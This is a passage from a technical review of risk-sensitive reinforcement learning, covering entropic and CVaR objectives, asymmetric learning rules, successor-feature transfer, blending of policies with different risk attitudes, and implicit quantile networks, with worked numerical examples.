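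They also ran the policies for κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4 10,000 times each from a state in which a crash was likely. The more risk-averse policies had fewer losses, while the distribution of gains hardly changed. This is an advantage over penalizing variance, which also treats unusually large gains as risk. The result comes from a single artificial market and a deliberately dangerous starting state, so it does not show how much the caution would reduce average profit in ordinary conditions.

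### A smooth version of the rule

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a rule of this kind that would estimate the entropic value. They started from the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a model of animal learning in which an estimate moves towards a result only if a stimulus is present. They replaced the switch for the stimulus with a smooth weight between 0 and 2:

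v ← v + 2ησ(β(x − v))(x − v), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

At β = −0.2, a result 5 points above the estimate has a weight of 0.54 and a result 5 points below it has a weight of 1.46. The ratio of the second weight to the first grows with the distance from the estimate, whereas under the κ rule it is always (1 + κ)/(1 − κ). At β = 0, both weights are 1 and this is the ordinary rule.

If the results are normally distributed with mean μ and variance Var, the estimate v settles exactly at their entropic value, μ + (β/2)Var. A result at a distance d above v is exp(−2d(v − μ)/Var) times as likely as one at the same distance below it and has exp(βd) times the weight. The moves these two results cause cancel on average if the product of the two factors is 1, which is true for every d at this value of v.

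For other distributions the two values differ. At β = −0.2, the estimate for option B settles at 1.99, although its entropic value is 3.03. The difference is smaller when β is near zero, and the agent switches from B to A at β = −0.055 instead of −0.057. Delétang and colleagues found the same kind of error in a test with 4,000 samples. Their estimates were accurate for normal data but wrong for data spread evenly between −2 and 2, though for both a higher β gave a higher estimate.

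Delétang and colleagues argue that, because of the logarithm, no rule can estimate the entropic value from single results under general distributions. This is too strong, since Borkar's version of Q-learning averages the exponentials first and takes the logarithm afterwards. The smooth rule's advantage is stability. In the earlier example, a single result of 0 lowered Borkar's estimate from 50 to 11.5. The smooth rule lowers it to 40, because no weight can exceed 2. However, if a bad starting value puts nearly all results on the side with a weight near 0, the smooth rule's estimate hardly moves, so Delétang and colleagues suggest setting a minimum weight for the first few updates.

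### Asymmetric learning in people

An agent with such a rule needs no information about variance or risk. It becomes cautious because worse-than-expected results change its estimates more than better-than-expected ones do, which makes the rule attractive as a model of people and animals. Delétang and colleagues cite two works in support. Yael Niv and co-authors reported in 2012 that prediction errors (the differences between results and expectations) in the human brain showed signs of a risk-sensitive learning process. Samuel Gershman's 2015 work on learning rates concerns the stronger response to negative errors that the rule predicts for risk-averse learners.

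*Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) generalized the idea by applying a utility function to the prediction error, which changes how the agent treats probabilities as well as rewards. With suitable functions, the agents treated gains and losses differently and distorted probabilities in a similar way to people, as predicted by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of human choice.

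Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the κ rule is a special case of the value function in prospect theory. That function raises gains and losses to powers, usually below 1, which produces risk aversion over gains and risk-seeking over losses. The κ rule sets both powers to 1 and keeps only the different weights for gains and losses. Their method infers a learner's parameters from its observed choices. They demonstrated it on a grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers who respond to price changes, using prices and travel times from a real company. Those data make the decision problem realistic, but we cannot tell from them whether passengers learn in this way.

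Choices alone may not settle the question because slow learning and habit can look like risk aversion, as in Gagne and Dayan's simulations. An asymmetric learning rate could also explain such choices, so a good fit to behaviour alone is weaker evidence than a good fit to both behaviour and brain activity.

### Five agents and two arms

Delétang and colleagues first tested their rule in a grid world where an agent had 25 steps to reach a reward of 1 and lost 1 point for each step it spent in water. On half the steps, wind pushed the agent in a random direction. They trained five neural-network agents, with β evenly spaced from −0.8 to 0.8. The risk-averse agents took a long detour around the water, the neutral one took a middle path, and the risk-seeking ones took the shortest route, right beside the water. Time in the water rose steadily with β. The neutral agent had the highest average return,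 and the agent with β = −0.8 sometimes failed to reach the goal.

The second test measured how much reward an agent would give up to avoid risk. It used a bandit with two options, called arms. One arm always gave the same reward, and the other gave a random reward from a normal distribution with a variance of 0.5. The fixed reward and the risky arm's mean were drawn from a standard normal distribution at the start of each 20-round episode, and the agents had to discover both by trying the arms.

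Delétang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each value of β (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). They used meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many bandits so that it learns a way of exploring that works on a new one. Each agent had a memory of its earlier choices and rewards, so it could adapt within an episode without changing its parameters.

For an agent that knows the risky arm's mean μ, the exact entropic value of one play is μ + β/4. The agent with β = −1 should be indifferent between the risky arm and a certain payment 0.25 below μ, and the agent with β = 1 should be indifferent when the payment is 0.25 above μ. These premiums are modest, about a third of the risky arm's standard deviation of 0.71. An agent that is still unsure of μ faces more variance, so its premium should be larger.

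In the last round, the indifference boundary mostly moved as expected. It lay below the line of equal means for the risk-averse agents and rose above it as β increased. So each of the five separately trained policies had a different risk attitude, at least in the part of the task where the boundary was clear.

The agents with β = −1 and −0.5 chose almost at random over a large range of payments, and whether they did so seemed to depend only on the risky arm. Delétang and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. They suggest that a risk-averse agent acts as if it faced an opponent, and randomizing can be the best strategy against an opponent. But they note that their agents always take the action with the highest estimated value, so the agents cannot randomize on purpose. The apparent randomness must come from differences between the 30 runs behind each point, such as luck with the risky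 arm in the early rounds. This doesn't fully explain the results either, because the certain payment should then matter too.

Another unexpected result was that the agent with β = 0 was slightly risk-averse, which the paper attributes to random exploration during training. The β used in training therefore does not guarantee the resulting policy's attitude to risk. A developer should measure a stored policy's choices between certain and risky payments before offering it as "neutral".

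### Changing the training experience

In a follow-up, *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) kept the learning rule risk-neutral and changed the agent's experience instead. During training, the environment multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(β × the agent's estimate of its value), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A negative β makes bad outcomes more frequent, so an agent that learns ordinary averages in the altered environment behaves cautiously in the original one.

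In the game-theory reading of the entropic value, the imaginary opponent changes the odds in exactly the same way, but that reading also adds a penalty to the mean. Without the penalty, the agent values option B at 1.00 instead of 3.03 at β = −0.2. For small β, its value is about the mean plus β times the variance, instead of the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The same β therefore produces roughly twice as much risk aversion as in the 2021 experiments, so developers cannot compare policies from the two methods by β alone.

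Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained agents to respond to ambiguity, which they define as uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. They first trained several networks to estimate values in a set of situations. The networks' estimates come to match in those situations but differ in unfamiliar ones, because the networks started from different random parameters. A further policy receives only these estimates as input and learns how to act when they differ. It becomes cautious in new situations if differing estimates led to low rewards in training, and bold if they led to high rewards.

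With this approach, an agent learns its attitude to risk from experience, so it could become cautious in one kind of situation and bold in another. A user who wants to change the attitude in the same situation still needs several policies, because the altered odds depend on a β that the designer sets for training.

### Reusing stored policies on new tasks

So far, each stored policy has served the task and risk level it was trained for. *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (Gimelfarb, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) combines stored policies to solve new tasks in the same environment. Its method uses two older ideas, successor features and generalized policy improvement, and replaces expected returns with entropic values in both.

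Successor features let an agent evaluate a stored policy on a new task without further training. Suppose an agent collects circles, squares and triangles, and tasks differ only in what each shape is worth. A stored policy collects on average 4 circles, 1 square and 2 triangles. These averages are its successor features, usually written ψ. If the shapes are worth 1, −1 and 0.5, the policy's expected return is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. If the values change to 0, 1 and 1, it is 3. In general, the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, and the expected return is ψ·w, where w lists the weights. The agent stores ψ for each policy, state and action, so it can compute the expected return for any w.

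Generalized policy improvement uses these evaluations to choose actions. In each state, the agent estimates the return from taking each possible action and then following each stored policy, and it takes the action with the highest estimate under any of those policies. Because it does this in every state, it can switch between stored policies along the way. If the evaluations are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that this guarantee does not depend on successor features, which are one way to get the evaluations.

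Gimelfarb and colleagues proved that the guarantee also holds when the agent ranks actions by entropic value. The agent must also evaluate the stored policies by entropic value, even if they are already risk-averse. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with two kinds of trap. One stored policy was trained with a penalty of 20 for both kinds and takes a safe route, while the other was trained with no penalties and takes a dangerous one. In the new task, only one kind carries the penalty of 20. With β = −0.1, the agent combined parts of both policies into the best route, which it did not find when it evaluated the same policies by expected return.

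Errors in evaluation weaken the guarantee. If each entropic value is off by at most e and n steps remain, the combined policy can be worse than the best stored one by up to 2ne. A further theorem bounds how far the combined policy falls short of the best possible policy for the new task. If each stored policy is optimal for its own task, and the new task's reward at any step differs by at most D from the reward in the most similar of those tasks, the shortfall is at most 2n(D + e). With 100 steps, exact evaluations and D = 0.1, the bound is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is a fifth of the largest possible return, so the guarantee is useful mainly for short tasks or very similar ones.

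### Estimating the variance

To evaluate a policy at different risk levels, the agent needs more than average counts. Gimelfarb and colleagues also store a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the feature totals vary and how they vary together. They then use the approximation for small β:

entropic value ≈ ψ·w + (β/2) wᵀΣw

In the shapes example, suppose the number of circles has a variance of 4 and the other counts never vary. With circles worth 1 and β = −0.5, the agent subtracts 0.25 × 4 = 1 from the expected return of 4 and values the policy at 3. The agent can change w or β without retraining because ψ and Σ don't depend on them. With 10 features, it stores 10 averages and 55 variances and covariances for each policy, state and action.

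The approximation limits the usable range of β. For option C at β = −0.2, it is 3.9 too low. This error counts towards e in the guarantees, so even for a single step the bound allows a loss of 7.8, which is more than the expected return of any of the three options. The two theorems are exact for entropic values, but the system in the experiments has their full guarantees only when β is small or the returns are close to normal.

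One of the two test environments was a grid of four rooms, where an agent picked up objects of three classes. The objects' values changed at random every 20,000 steps, which started a new task. Some cells held traps that occasionally ended the episode with a penalty. Over 128 tasks, the risk-averse agent (β = −2) collected less reward than the risk-neutral one, as expected, because it avoided objects near traps. It failed less often as the tasks went on, while the risk-neutral agent failed slightly more often. The risk-averse agent also collected far more reward than two agents that reused old policies without successor features.

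The other environment was a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The agent trained on 4 target positions and was tested on 8 others. Random penalties applied near some targets, most of them not seen in training. On all four training tasks, the risk-averse agent quickly passed 75% of the return of a fully trained conventional agent. On the new targets it failed much less often than the risk-neutral version with successor features, because it kept the arm close to the target but outside the dangerous area. Failures fell sharply as β became more negative and levelled off at about β = −4, while average return declined gradually.

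For the arm, Gimelfarb and colleagues could not estimate Σ reliably, so they learned a separate distribution for each feature and ignored how features vary together. This can understate risk. If two features each have a variance of 1 and always rise and fall together, their sum has a variance of 4, but the separate estimates add up to only 2. The risk-averse agent avoided the dangerous areas, but its ratio of average return to standard deviation was not always better than the risk-neutral agent's, partly because unstable policies and poor estimates on unfamiliar targets added variation. Gimelfarb and colleagues considered better estimates of joint distributions the main way to improve the method, and the extension to tail risk an open problem.

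### What each extra level costs

The computation needed to train separate policies grows in proportion to their number. The five agents in the water grid took 22.5 hours on graphics processors, or 4.5 hours per risk level, and the five bandit agents took 10 hours. Small networks take little computation to train, but a language model with billions of parameters needs another long training run and another large set of stored parameters for each risk level.

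The choice of levels matters as much as their number. Suppose a developer stores the best policies for options A, B and C at β = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Both risk-averse policies take A and both risk-seeking ones take C, so two of the five are redundant. A user who wants β = −0.1 gets the nearest policy, the neutral one, which takes B. At β = −0.1, B is worth 4.30, which is 0.70 less than A. Storing the policies on the optimality front of Marthe and colleagues would avoid both problems, but computing the front requires a known model of the task.

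Without such a model, a developer can still limit the loss. If returns span a range R, the entropic value of any policy rises by at most R²/8 for each unit of β. A policy that is optimal at one value of β therefore loses at most R²/8 times the difference in β when used at another. For returns between 0 and 10, keeping the loss below 0.5 for every β from −1 to 1 takes 25 policies, trained at evenly spaced values of β. Doubling the range of returns raises the number to 100. These are worst-case figures, and a task with few breakpoints needs far fewer policies.

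Generalized policy improvement can reduce the loss at risk levels between the stored ones. The agent evaluates the stored policies at the level the user wants and is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best of them, even if they were trained for another β. In a single choice between A, B and C, it always finds the right option because it evaluates every action.

An agent that chooses among stored policies can still miss the best plan in longer tasks. Suppose it can take a certain 5.5 or move on to a choice between A, B and C, and has stored only the policies for β = −0.2 and β = +0.2. One of these policies chooses A and the other chooses C. If the user now asks for β = 0, A and C are each worth 5, so the agent takes the 5.5, even though moving on and choosing B would be worth 6. The main experiments with successor features do not show how often this happens, because they test each agent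 at the β used in its training.

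## Interpolating between policies with different risk attitudes

An agent that has stored a cautious policy and a bold one might serve a user whose attitude to risk lies in between by blending the two, instead of training a third. "Interpolation" can mean several kinds of blend, which behave differently. One kind, mixing the action probabilities of two policies, also improves sample efficiency when training for CVaR, and Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) used it for this purpose in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*.

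### Why training on the worst episodes can stall

A policy-gradient method for CVaR runs a batch of N episodes and finds the return q that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. Each episode with a return G at or below q gets the weight (G − q)/(αN), and all other episodes get 0. With α = 0.05 and a batch of 400 episodes, the gradient estimate uses only 20 of them.

Even those 20 are useless if they all have the same return, because then G equals q and every weight is 0. Suppose an agent with α = 0.3 chooses option A 10% of the time and option B 90% of the time. It gets 0 in 45% of episodes, so the worst 30% are all zeros. Always choosing A would raise its CVaR from 0 to 5, but the returns from A are too high to be among the worst 30%, so they are left out of the calculation. A small increase in the probability of A does not change the CVaR either, so a more accurate estimate of the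 gradient would not help. The agent gets a signal only once it chooses A more than 40% of the time.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call this problem "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They demonstrate it in a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points. This route has the higher mean return, but the worst 5% of crossings lose an average of about 76 points to the guard, so the long route is better at α = 0.05. Standard CVaR training failed to find the long route. At one stage, up to 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard and had the same low return.

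Greenberg and colleagues also bound the chance of recovery. If a fraction f of the policy's returns share the lowest value, and f is larger than α, the probability of getting any signal within n updates is at most:

n exp(−2N(f − α)²)

With α = 0.05, f = 0.25 and batches of 400 episodes, the probability of recovering within a million updates is less than one in ten million. Larger batches make this less likely, because recovery requires a batch with unusually few of the bad episodes.

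Their algorithm, CeSoR, makes two changes. It starts training at α = 1 and lowers α gradually, so that successful episodes count at first. It also learns to generate difficult conditions more often, such as a maze with more guards, and reweights the episodes to correct for this. If it could generate exactly the worst fraction α of episodes, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its former value. However, the developer must be able to control the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

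### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo and colleagues wanted a method that works without such control. They observed that many tasks call for caution in only a few states. A driver on an empty highway, for instance, can simply follow the road. Their agent therefore combines a risk-neutral policy πⁿ with an adjustable policy π′:

π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a|s)

The state-dependent weight w(s) lies between 0 and 1. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. Implicit Q-learning separately trains πⁿ on stored episodes, including those that the CVaR gradient does not use. As πⁿ improves, the agent reaches its goal more often, so fewer episodes end in the same failure and the worst returns start to differ.

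The first test was a 6 × 6 grid maze. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for reaching the goal, and one square on the short route adds noise with a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1, crossing that square once lowers the CVaR by about 53 points, far more than the extra steps of the long route lower it. The trained agent relied on π′ mainly near the start, where the two routes separate, and followed πⁿ for most of the rest. Ordinary CVaR training did not learn a reasonable policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the mixture was given a finished risk-neutral policy, whereas in the other environments it had to learn one during training.

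| Environment | Where the reward is noisy | Standard deviation of noise | α | Episodes per update | Episodes in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | One square on the short route | 30 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| Lunar lander | Landing on the right | 100 | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| Inverted pendulum | Position above 0.04 | 10 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah and Ant (walking robots) | Position below −3 | 50 | 0.2 | 15 | 3 |

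In the lunar lander, the mixture ended with about the same return as REINFORCE, a basic risk-neutral policy-gradient method, but landed on the left more often. Ordinary CVaR training succeeded with the pendulum, but the two walking robots it trained barely moved from the starting point, while those trained with the mixture walked away from the noisy region. Luo and colleagues also tested two methods that learn return distributions, one that applies the same α afresh at every step and one that keeps track of past reward. Neither learned a reasonable policy in the lander, and both generally did poorly in the pendulum and robot tasks. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the methods' objectives, which differ from the CVaR of the total return.

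These results come from ten training runs per method. Outside the maze, the agent could avoid risk with little or no loss of average return, because the noise averages zero and Luo and colleagues changed the robots' rewards so that walking in either direction had the same mean. The experiments show that the mixture can find a cautious policy, but not how well it handles a real trade-off between caution and average return.

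In a driving game with α = 0.05, the mixture and CeSoR both beat ordinary CVaR training, and CeSoR did slightly better than the mixture. Gradually lowering α made the mixture learn faster at first but did not change its final mean return. When CeSoR's control over the conditions was added as well, the mixture matched CeSoR. The mixture is therefore mainly useful when a developer cannot choose the conditions.

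The risk-neutral policy also has to perform well in the states that the risk-averse agent visits. When Luo and colleagues trained πⁿ for 3,000 episodes in the lunar lander and froze it, the mixture learned a worse policy. They suspect that πⁿ had too little training on the safer route, because its own training concentrated on the states it tended to visit.

Another limit is that πⁿ improves the worst returns only if they come from incompetence, such as never reaching the goal. In the choice between A and B, the risk-neutral policy itself causes returns of 0. If w is 0.5 and π′ picks A or B at random, the agent gets 0 in 37.5% of episodes. At α = 0.3, it still receives no signal, because the worst 30% of returns are all 0.

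The user also cannot choose a risk attitude by adjusting the weight w, because training fits both w and π′ to one value of α. A different α requires new training. To offer several risk attitudes without retraining, an agent has to combine trained policies. It can pick one at random for each episode, mix their action probabilities at each step, or average their logits or network weights.

### Picking a policy at random for each episode

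Choosing at random between two policies can never give a higher CVaR than the better of the two. Suppose the agent uses a bold policy with probability w and a cautious one otherwise, so that its return distribution is the weighted average of theirs. As in the earlier method with a running total, CVaR is the highest value, over all targets b, of b minus 1/α times the average shortfall below b. For a fixed b, this is an expected value, so its value for the mixture is the weighted average of its values for the two policies. The best b may differ between the two policies, but the mixture has to use the same b for both. Its CVaR is therefore at most the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs (CVaR is convex in the return distribution), and that average is never above the higher of the two.

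The mixture can even have a lower CVaR than both policies. At α = 6/7, options A and B both have a CVaR of 5. If a coin toss decides between them, the agent gets 0 with probability 0.25, 5 with probability 0.5 and 12 with probability 0.25, and the CVaR is 4.42. Under both CVaR and the entropic measure, the value of a random choice never exceeds that of the better policy, but the entropic value also never falls below that of the worse one.

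Convexity also makes it harder to train an agent by lowering α gradually, as CeSoR does. At α = 0.8, an agent that always takes B has a CVaR of 4.5 and one that always takes A has a CVaR of 5, but one that takes A 60% of the time has a CVaR of only 3.75. Suppose training at α = 1 has taught an agent to choose B 95% of the time. As α falls, choosing A slightly more often lowers the CVaR until α reaches 0.525, raises it between 0.525 and 0.475, and has no effect below that. The agent has to switch to A while α is in this narrow range, so if α falls too fast, the agent will still be mostly choosing B.

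### Mixing action probabilities at each step

For a single decision, mixing two policies' action probabilities is the same as picking one of the policies at random. With several decisions, the agent makes a new random choice at each step and can follow paths that neither policy would take, so the convexity argument no longer applies.

Suppose one policy turns left at two junctions in a row, the other turns right at both, and each earns 5. An agent that averages their action probabilities at each junction takes one left and one right turn in half of its episodes. If such a path earns 12, the mixture has a CVaR of 8.1 at α = 0.9, higher than the 5 of either policy. If the path ends in a crash and earns 0, the CVaR is 2.2. A user therefore cannot reliably control risk with a fixed mixing weight. The state-dependent weight of Luo and colleagues avoids this problem because the agent can learn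 during training where to switch between policies.

### Averaging logits

A neural-network policy usually computes a score for each action, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides the results by their sum, which gives the action probabilities. If an agent averages the logits of two policies, with weight w on the second, the result is a geometric average of their probabilities:

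π_mix = π₀^(1−w) × π₁^w / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the result of interpolating between a cautious and a bold policy at w = 0.5.

| Policy | Safe | Moderate | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Bold | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Average of logits | 0.385 | 0.230 | 0.385 |

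Averaging the logits nearly triples the probability of the moderate action, but that action is still the least likely of the three. No other value of w between 0 and 1 makes it more likely. If the three actions are options A, B and C, a risk-neutral user wants B, which has a mean of 6, whereas the averaged policy has a mean of 5.23.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this limit for language models. Suppose one policy gives a set of responses a probability of at most ε₀, and the other gives the same set at most ε₁. By Hölder's inequality, the logit average gives that set a probability of at most:

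ε₀^(1−w) × ε₁^w / Z

In the table, Z is 0.348, so the bound for the moderate action is 0.08 / 0.348 = 0.23, which equals the action's probability under the averaged policy. If the ideal policy for an intermediate user chose that action 90% of the time, the averaged policy would be 67 percentage points short.

The paper's example has a safe, a balanced and an unsafe response. One policy strongly prefers the safe response and the other strongly prefers the unsafe one, and each gives the other two responses the same small probability δ. At w = 0.5, the interpolated policy gives the balanced response a probability of about √δ/2, or 7% if δ is 2%. The probabilities listed in the paper add up to slightly more than 1, but correcting them hardly changes this result.

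But the argument depends heavily on Z. Suppose the cautious policy in the table chooses the gamble with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the bold policy chooses the safe action with that same lower probability, and the difference is added to each policy's most likely action. Both policies still choose the moderate action only 8% of the time, but the logit average now chooses it 81% of the time. Averaging logits favours actions that both policies sometimes choose over actions that either policy almost never chooses, so it produces a compromise when each policy gives the moderate action a much higher probability than the opposite extreme. Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this, since one version of their bound requires the two policies not to be too far apart.

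Long responses are another exception. Suppose that at each junction, one policy turns left 99% of the time and the other turns right 99% of the time. A path with a left turn followed by a right turn has a probability of just under 1% under either policy, but 25% after averaging the logits. The paper's claim that logit mixing cannot make a response likely if both policies rarely produce it is therefore too strong. When Liu and colleagues compared logit mixing with a jointly trained model on three benchmarks, logit mixing scored lower on each, but the scores alone do not show whether this was because it failed to produce compromises.

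### Why blending rewards is easier than blending risk levels

There is one case in which averaging logits gives exactly the right answer. Language-model training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model π_ref. If the penalty has strength ρ, the best policy for a reward r is proportional to:

π_ref × exp(r/ρ)

The geometric average of two such policies has the same form, with the weighted average of the two rewards in place of r. So if one model learned to be helpful and another to be brief, averaging the logits of complete responses gives the best policy for a user who cares about both. In practice, a model averages logits one token at a time, which only approximates that policy.

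Risk levels do not combine in this way because an option's value is not linear in α or β. Suppose an agent uses the entropic values of A, B and C as its logits. Averaging the values at β = −0.2 and β = +0.2 gives 5, 6.00 and 7.38, so the blended agent prefers C, although a risk-neutral agent should prefer B. Averaging the values at β = −0.02 and β = +0.02 gives 5, 6.00 and 5.05, so the blended agent correctly prefers B. Near β = 0, the mean-variance approximation holds, and it is linear in β. Interpolation is therefore more reliable when the stored policies have similar risk levels, but covering the same range then requires storing more policies.

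### Averaging network weights

Averaging the weights of two networks produces a single network, so the agent does not have to run both. However, averaging can fail completely if the networks were trained independently. Suppose one network computes x in its first hidden unit and y in its second, and outputs x − y using output weights of 1 and −1. A second network swaps the hidden units, so its output weights are −1 and 1. Both networks output x − y, but the averaged network has output weights of 0 and always outputs 0.

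The method is more promising when both policies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. For small changes, a network's logits are approximately linear in its weights, so averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the logits. The method should then work well for blending rewards, for the reason given above, and less well for blending distant risk levels.

Researchers have used weight averaging mainly to combine models trained on different rewards. Liu and colleagues describe *Rewarded Soups* (2023), by Alexandre Ramé and co-authors, which trains one model for each reward and then averages the models' weights without further training. They also cite a 2024 method by Kaiwen Wang and co-authors that uses the weight a user gives each reward to control parameters in the model's attention layers, and they report that it was highly steerable. This work supports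 interpolating between rewards, but is only indirect evidence that interpolating between risk levels would work.

Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to CVaR by learning the blending weights. Their model has several sets of small parameter changes, and a small network maps α to a weight for each set. They learned this mapping because α affects the objective nonlinearly, especially when α is small. Training adjusts all the sets together, so one can specialize in responses that suit an intermediate risk level.

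In one version, the changes affect only the model's final layer, so its logits are a weighted average of the logits that the separate sets of changes would produce, as in logit mixing. That version performed only slightly worse than one that changes the attention layers. Averaging logits is therefore not the main obstacle to intermediate attitudes. Ordinary logit mixing is weak because it combines only two policies, neither of them trained for the risk attitude the user wants.

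## Applying a risk attitude at decision time to a learned return distribution

An agent can learn the return distribution of each action first, then rank the actions at decision time by whichever risk measure the user wants. Successor features with a stored variance are a simple version of this, but they work well only for β near zero. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the implicit quantile network (IQN), which estimates the whole distribution and so works with many more risk measures. Engineers have since used IQN to steer simulated boats and small drones.

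### Learning distributions instead of means

Distributional reinforcement learning replaces the expected return in the Bellman equation with the return itself. If Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, the distributional Bellman equation is:

Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′), in distribution

Here a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state. "In distribution" means that both sides give every possible return the same probability. Suppose an action gives a reward of 3 and then leads, with equal probability, to a state whose return is always 2 or to one play of option B, which gives 12 or 0. Without discounting, the return is 5 with probability 0.5, 15 with probability 0.25 and 3 with probability 0.25. An ordinary value function would keep only the mean of 7.

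For a fixed policy, repeated updates of this kind converge to the true distribution. When the agent also improves its policy, the means still converge but the distributions may not, because several policies can have the same mean and very different distributions. For example, options A and C both average 5, so a risk-neutral learner choosing only between them may end up predicting either a guaranteed 5 or a one-in-four chance of 20. The difference matters to anyone who later applies another risk attitude.

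### How the network returns any quantile

Quantile regression estimates a quantile from single results. To estimate the return below which a fraction τ of outcomes falls, the algorithm adjusts its estimate q after each result, with learning rate η:

q ← q + ητ if the result is above q

q ← q − η(1 − τ) if the result is below q

At τ = 0.25, a downward move is three times as large as an upward one, so the estimate settles where three times as many results fall above it as below it. Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule also treats good and bad surprises differently, but its moves are proportional to the size of the surprise, while the moves here depend only on its direction. IQN uses a slightly smoothed version in which size also matters for small errors.

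The earlier systems C51 and QR-DQN learned, respectively, the probabilities of 51 preset returns and the returns at preset quantile levels. IQN instead takes the quantile level τ as an input. The network turns the state into a list of features and uses 64 cosine functions of τ to compute a second list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists element by element and computes one return per action from the result. For each action, the output is a poor return at τ = 0.1 and a good one at τ = 0.9.

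In each training step, the algorithm draws several random levels for the current state and several for the next one. It adds the reward to each discounted return predicted for the next state, then compares every resulting target with every prediction for the current state. Dabney and colleagues found that eight levels for each state gave most of the benefit.

### Changing the attitude without retraining

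To choose an action, the agent queries the network at 32 random levels and averages the returns for each action. If it draws the levels evenly between 0 and 1, the average estimates the mean. To apply CVaR, it draws levels only between 0 and α. The network stays the same, so a user can change α between decisions.

Other distortion functions work in the same way. The agent draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and queries the level h⁻¹(u), where h is the distortion function. One example that covers all three attitudes is due to Shaun Wang:

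level = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + c)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A negative shift c moves the queries towards bad outcomes and a positive one towards good outcomes. If a network has learned the three options from the first section exactly, their values are:

| Levels that the agent queries | A: 5 for sure | B: 12 with probability 0.5 | C: 20 with probability 0.25 |
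|---|---|---|---|
| All levels equally | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Only up to 0.5 (CVaR, α = 0.5) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang, c = −1 | 5 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| Wang, c = +1 | 5 | 10.10 | 12.55 |

Drawing the levels at random makes the choice noisy. With 32 independent draws, the estimated mean of B falls below 5 about 19% of the time, and a risk-neutral agent would then take A by mistake. Evenly spaced levels avoid this problem. In an informal check, Dabney and colleagues did not find the number of draws important for their games.

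The agent also has to compare every available action, so the method needs a short list of actions. A robot with continuous controls cannot use it directly, which is why *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) trains a separate policy network that takes the risk level as an input.

### Risk attitudes in six Atari games

In 2018, Dabney and colleagues compared several risk attitudes on six Atari games and scored each by average points. Two risk-averse versions clearly beat the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault. The more cautious of the two, CVaR at α = 0.1, did worse on Qbert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking version with a Wang shift of 1.5 never beat the neutral one and was significantly worse on three games. A distortion function fitted to human choices made almost no difference.

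Surprisingly, caution can raise the average score, even though the risk-neutral version is the one that aims to maximize it. Dabney and colleagues suggest, without settling the question, that caution may keep the player alive longer, which in many games leads to more points.

The comparison did not test adjusting risk at decision time, though it is often taken as evidence for it. Training also used the distorted ranking to choose the next action a′ in the targets, so each risk attitude had its own trained network. The main achievement at the time was the risk-neutral version's median score over 57 games, which was 218% of human performance, compared with 193% for QR-DQN and 79% for DQN, the standard network that learns only means.

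### Predictions that assume the wrong later choices

Changing the risk attitude at decision time affects the agent's choices but not the network's predictions, which are still based on the later choices the training policy would make. Suppose an agent can take action X or action Y. Y gives a certain reward of 4, while X gives no immediate reward but leads to a choice between options A and B. A risk-neutral training policy chooses B because it has the higher mean, so the network predicts a return of either 12 or 0 after X.

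At α = 0.5, X scores 0 and Y scores 4, so the agent takes Y to avoid the gamble that could follow X. But if it had taken X, it would have applied α = 0.5 again at the next choice, refused the gamble and taken the certain 5, so choosing Y loses it a point.

A small change in risk attitude doesn't cause a mistake here. The predicted CVaR of X is above 4 as long as α is above 0.75, so an agent with α = 0.8 takes X and then correctly prefers A to B. An agent makes the mistake only when α is below 0.75. Risk-seeking agents can make a similar mistake. Suppose X leads to a choice between B and C, while Y gives a reward of 11. The network's prediction for X is based on choosing B afterwards, so an agent with a Wang shift of +1 values X at 10.10 and takes Y, even though taking X and then C would be worth 12.55 to it.

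In both cases the agent undervalues an action because it ignores how its risk attitude will improve the later choice. This does not happen if the neutral and adjusted policies would make the same later choices, or if no choices remain.

### Choosing by CVaR during training

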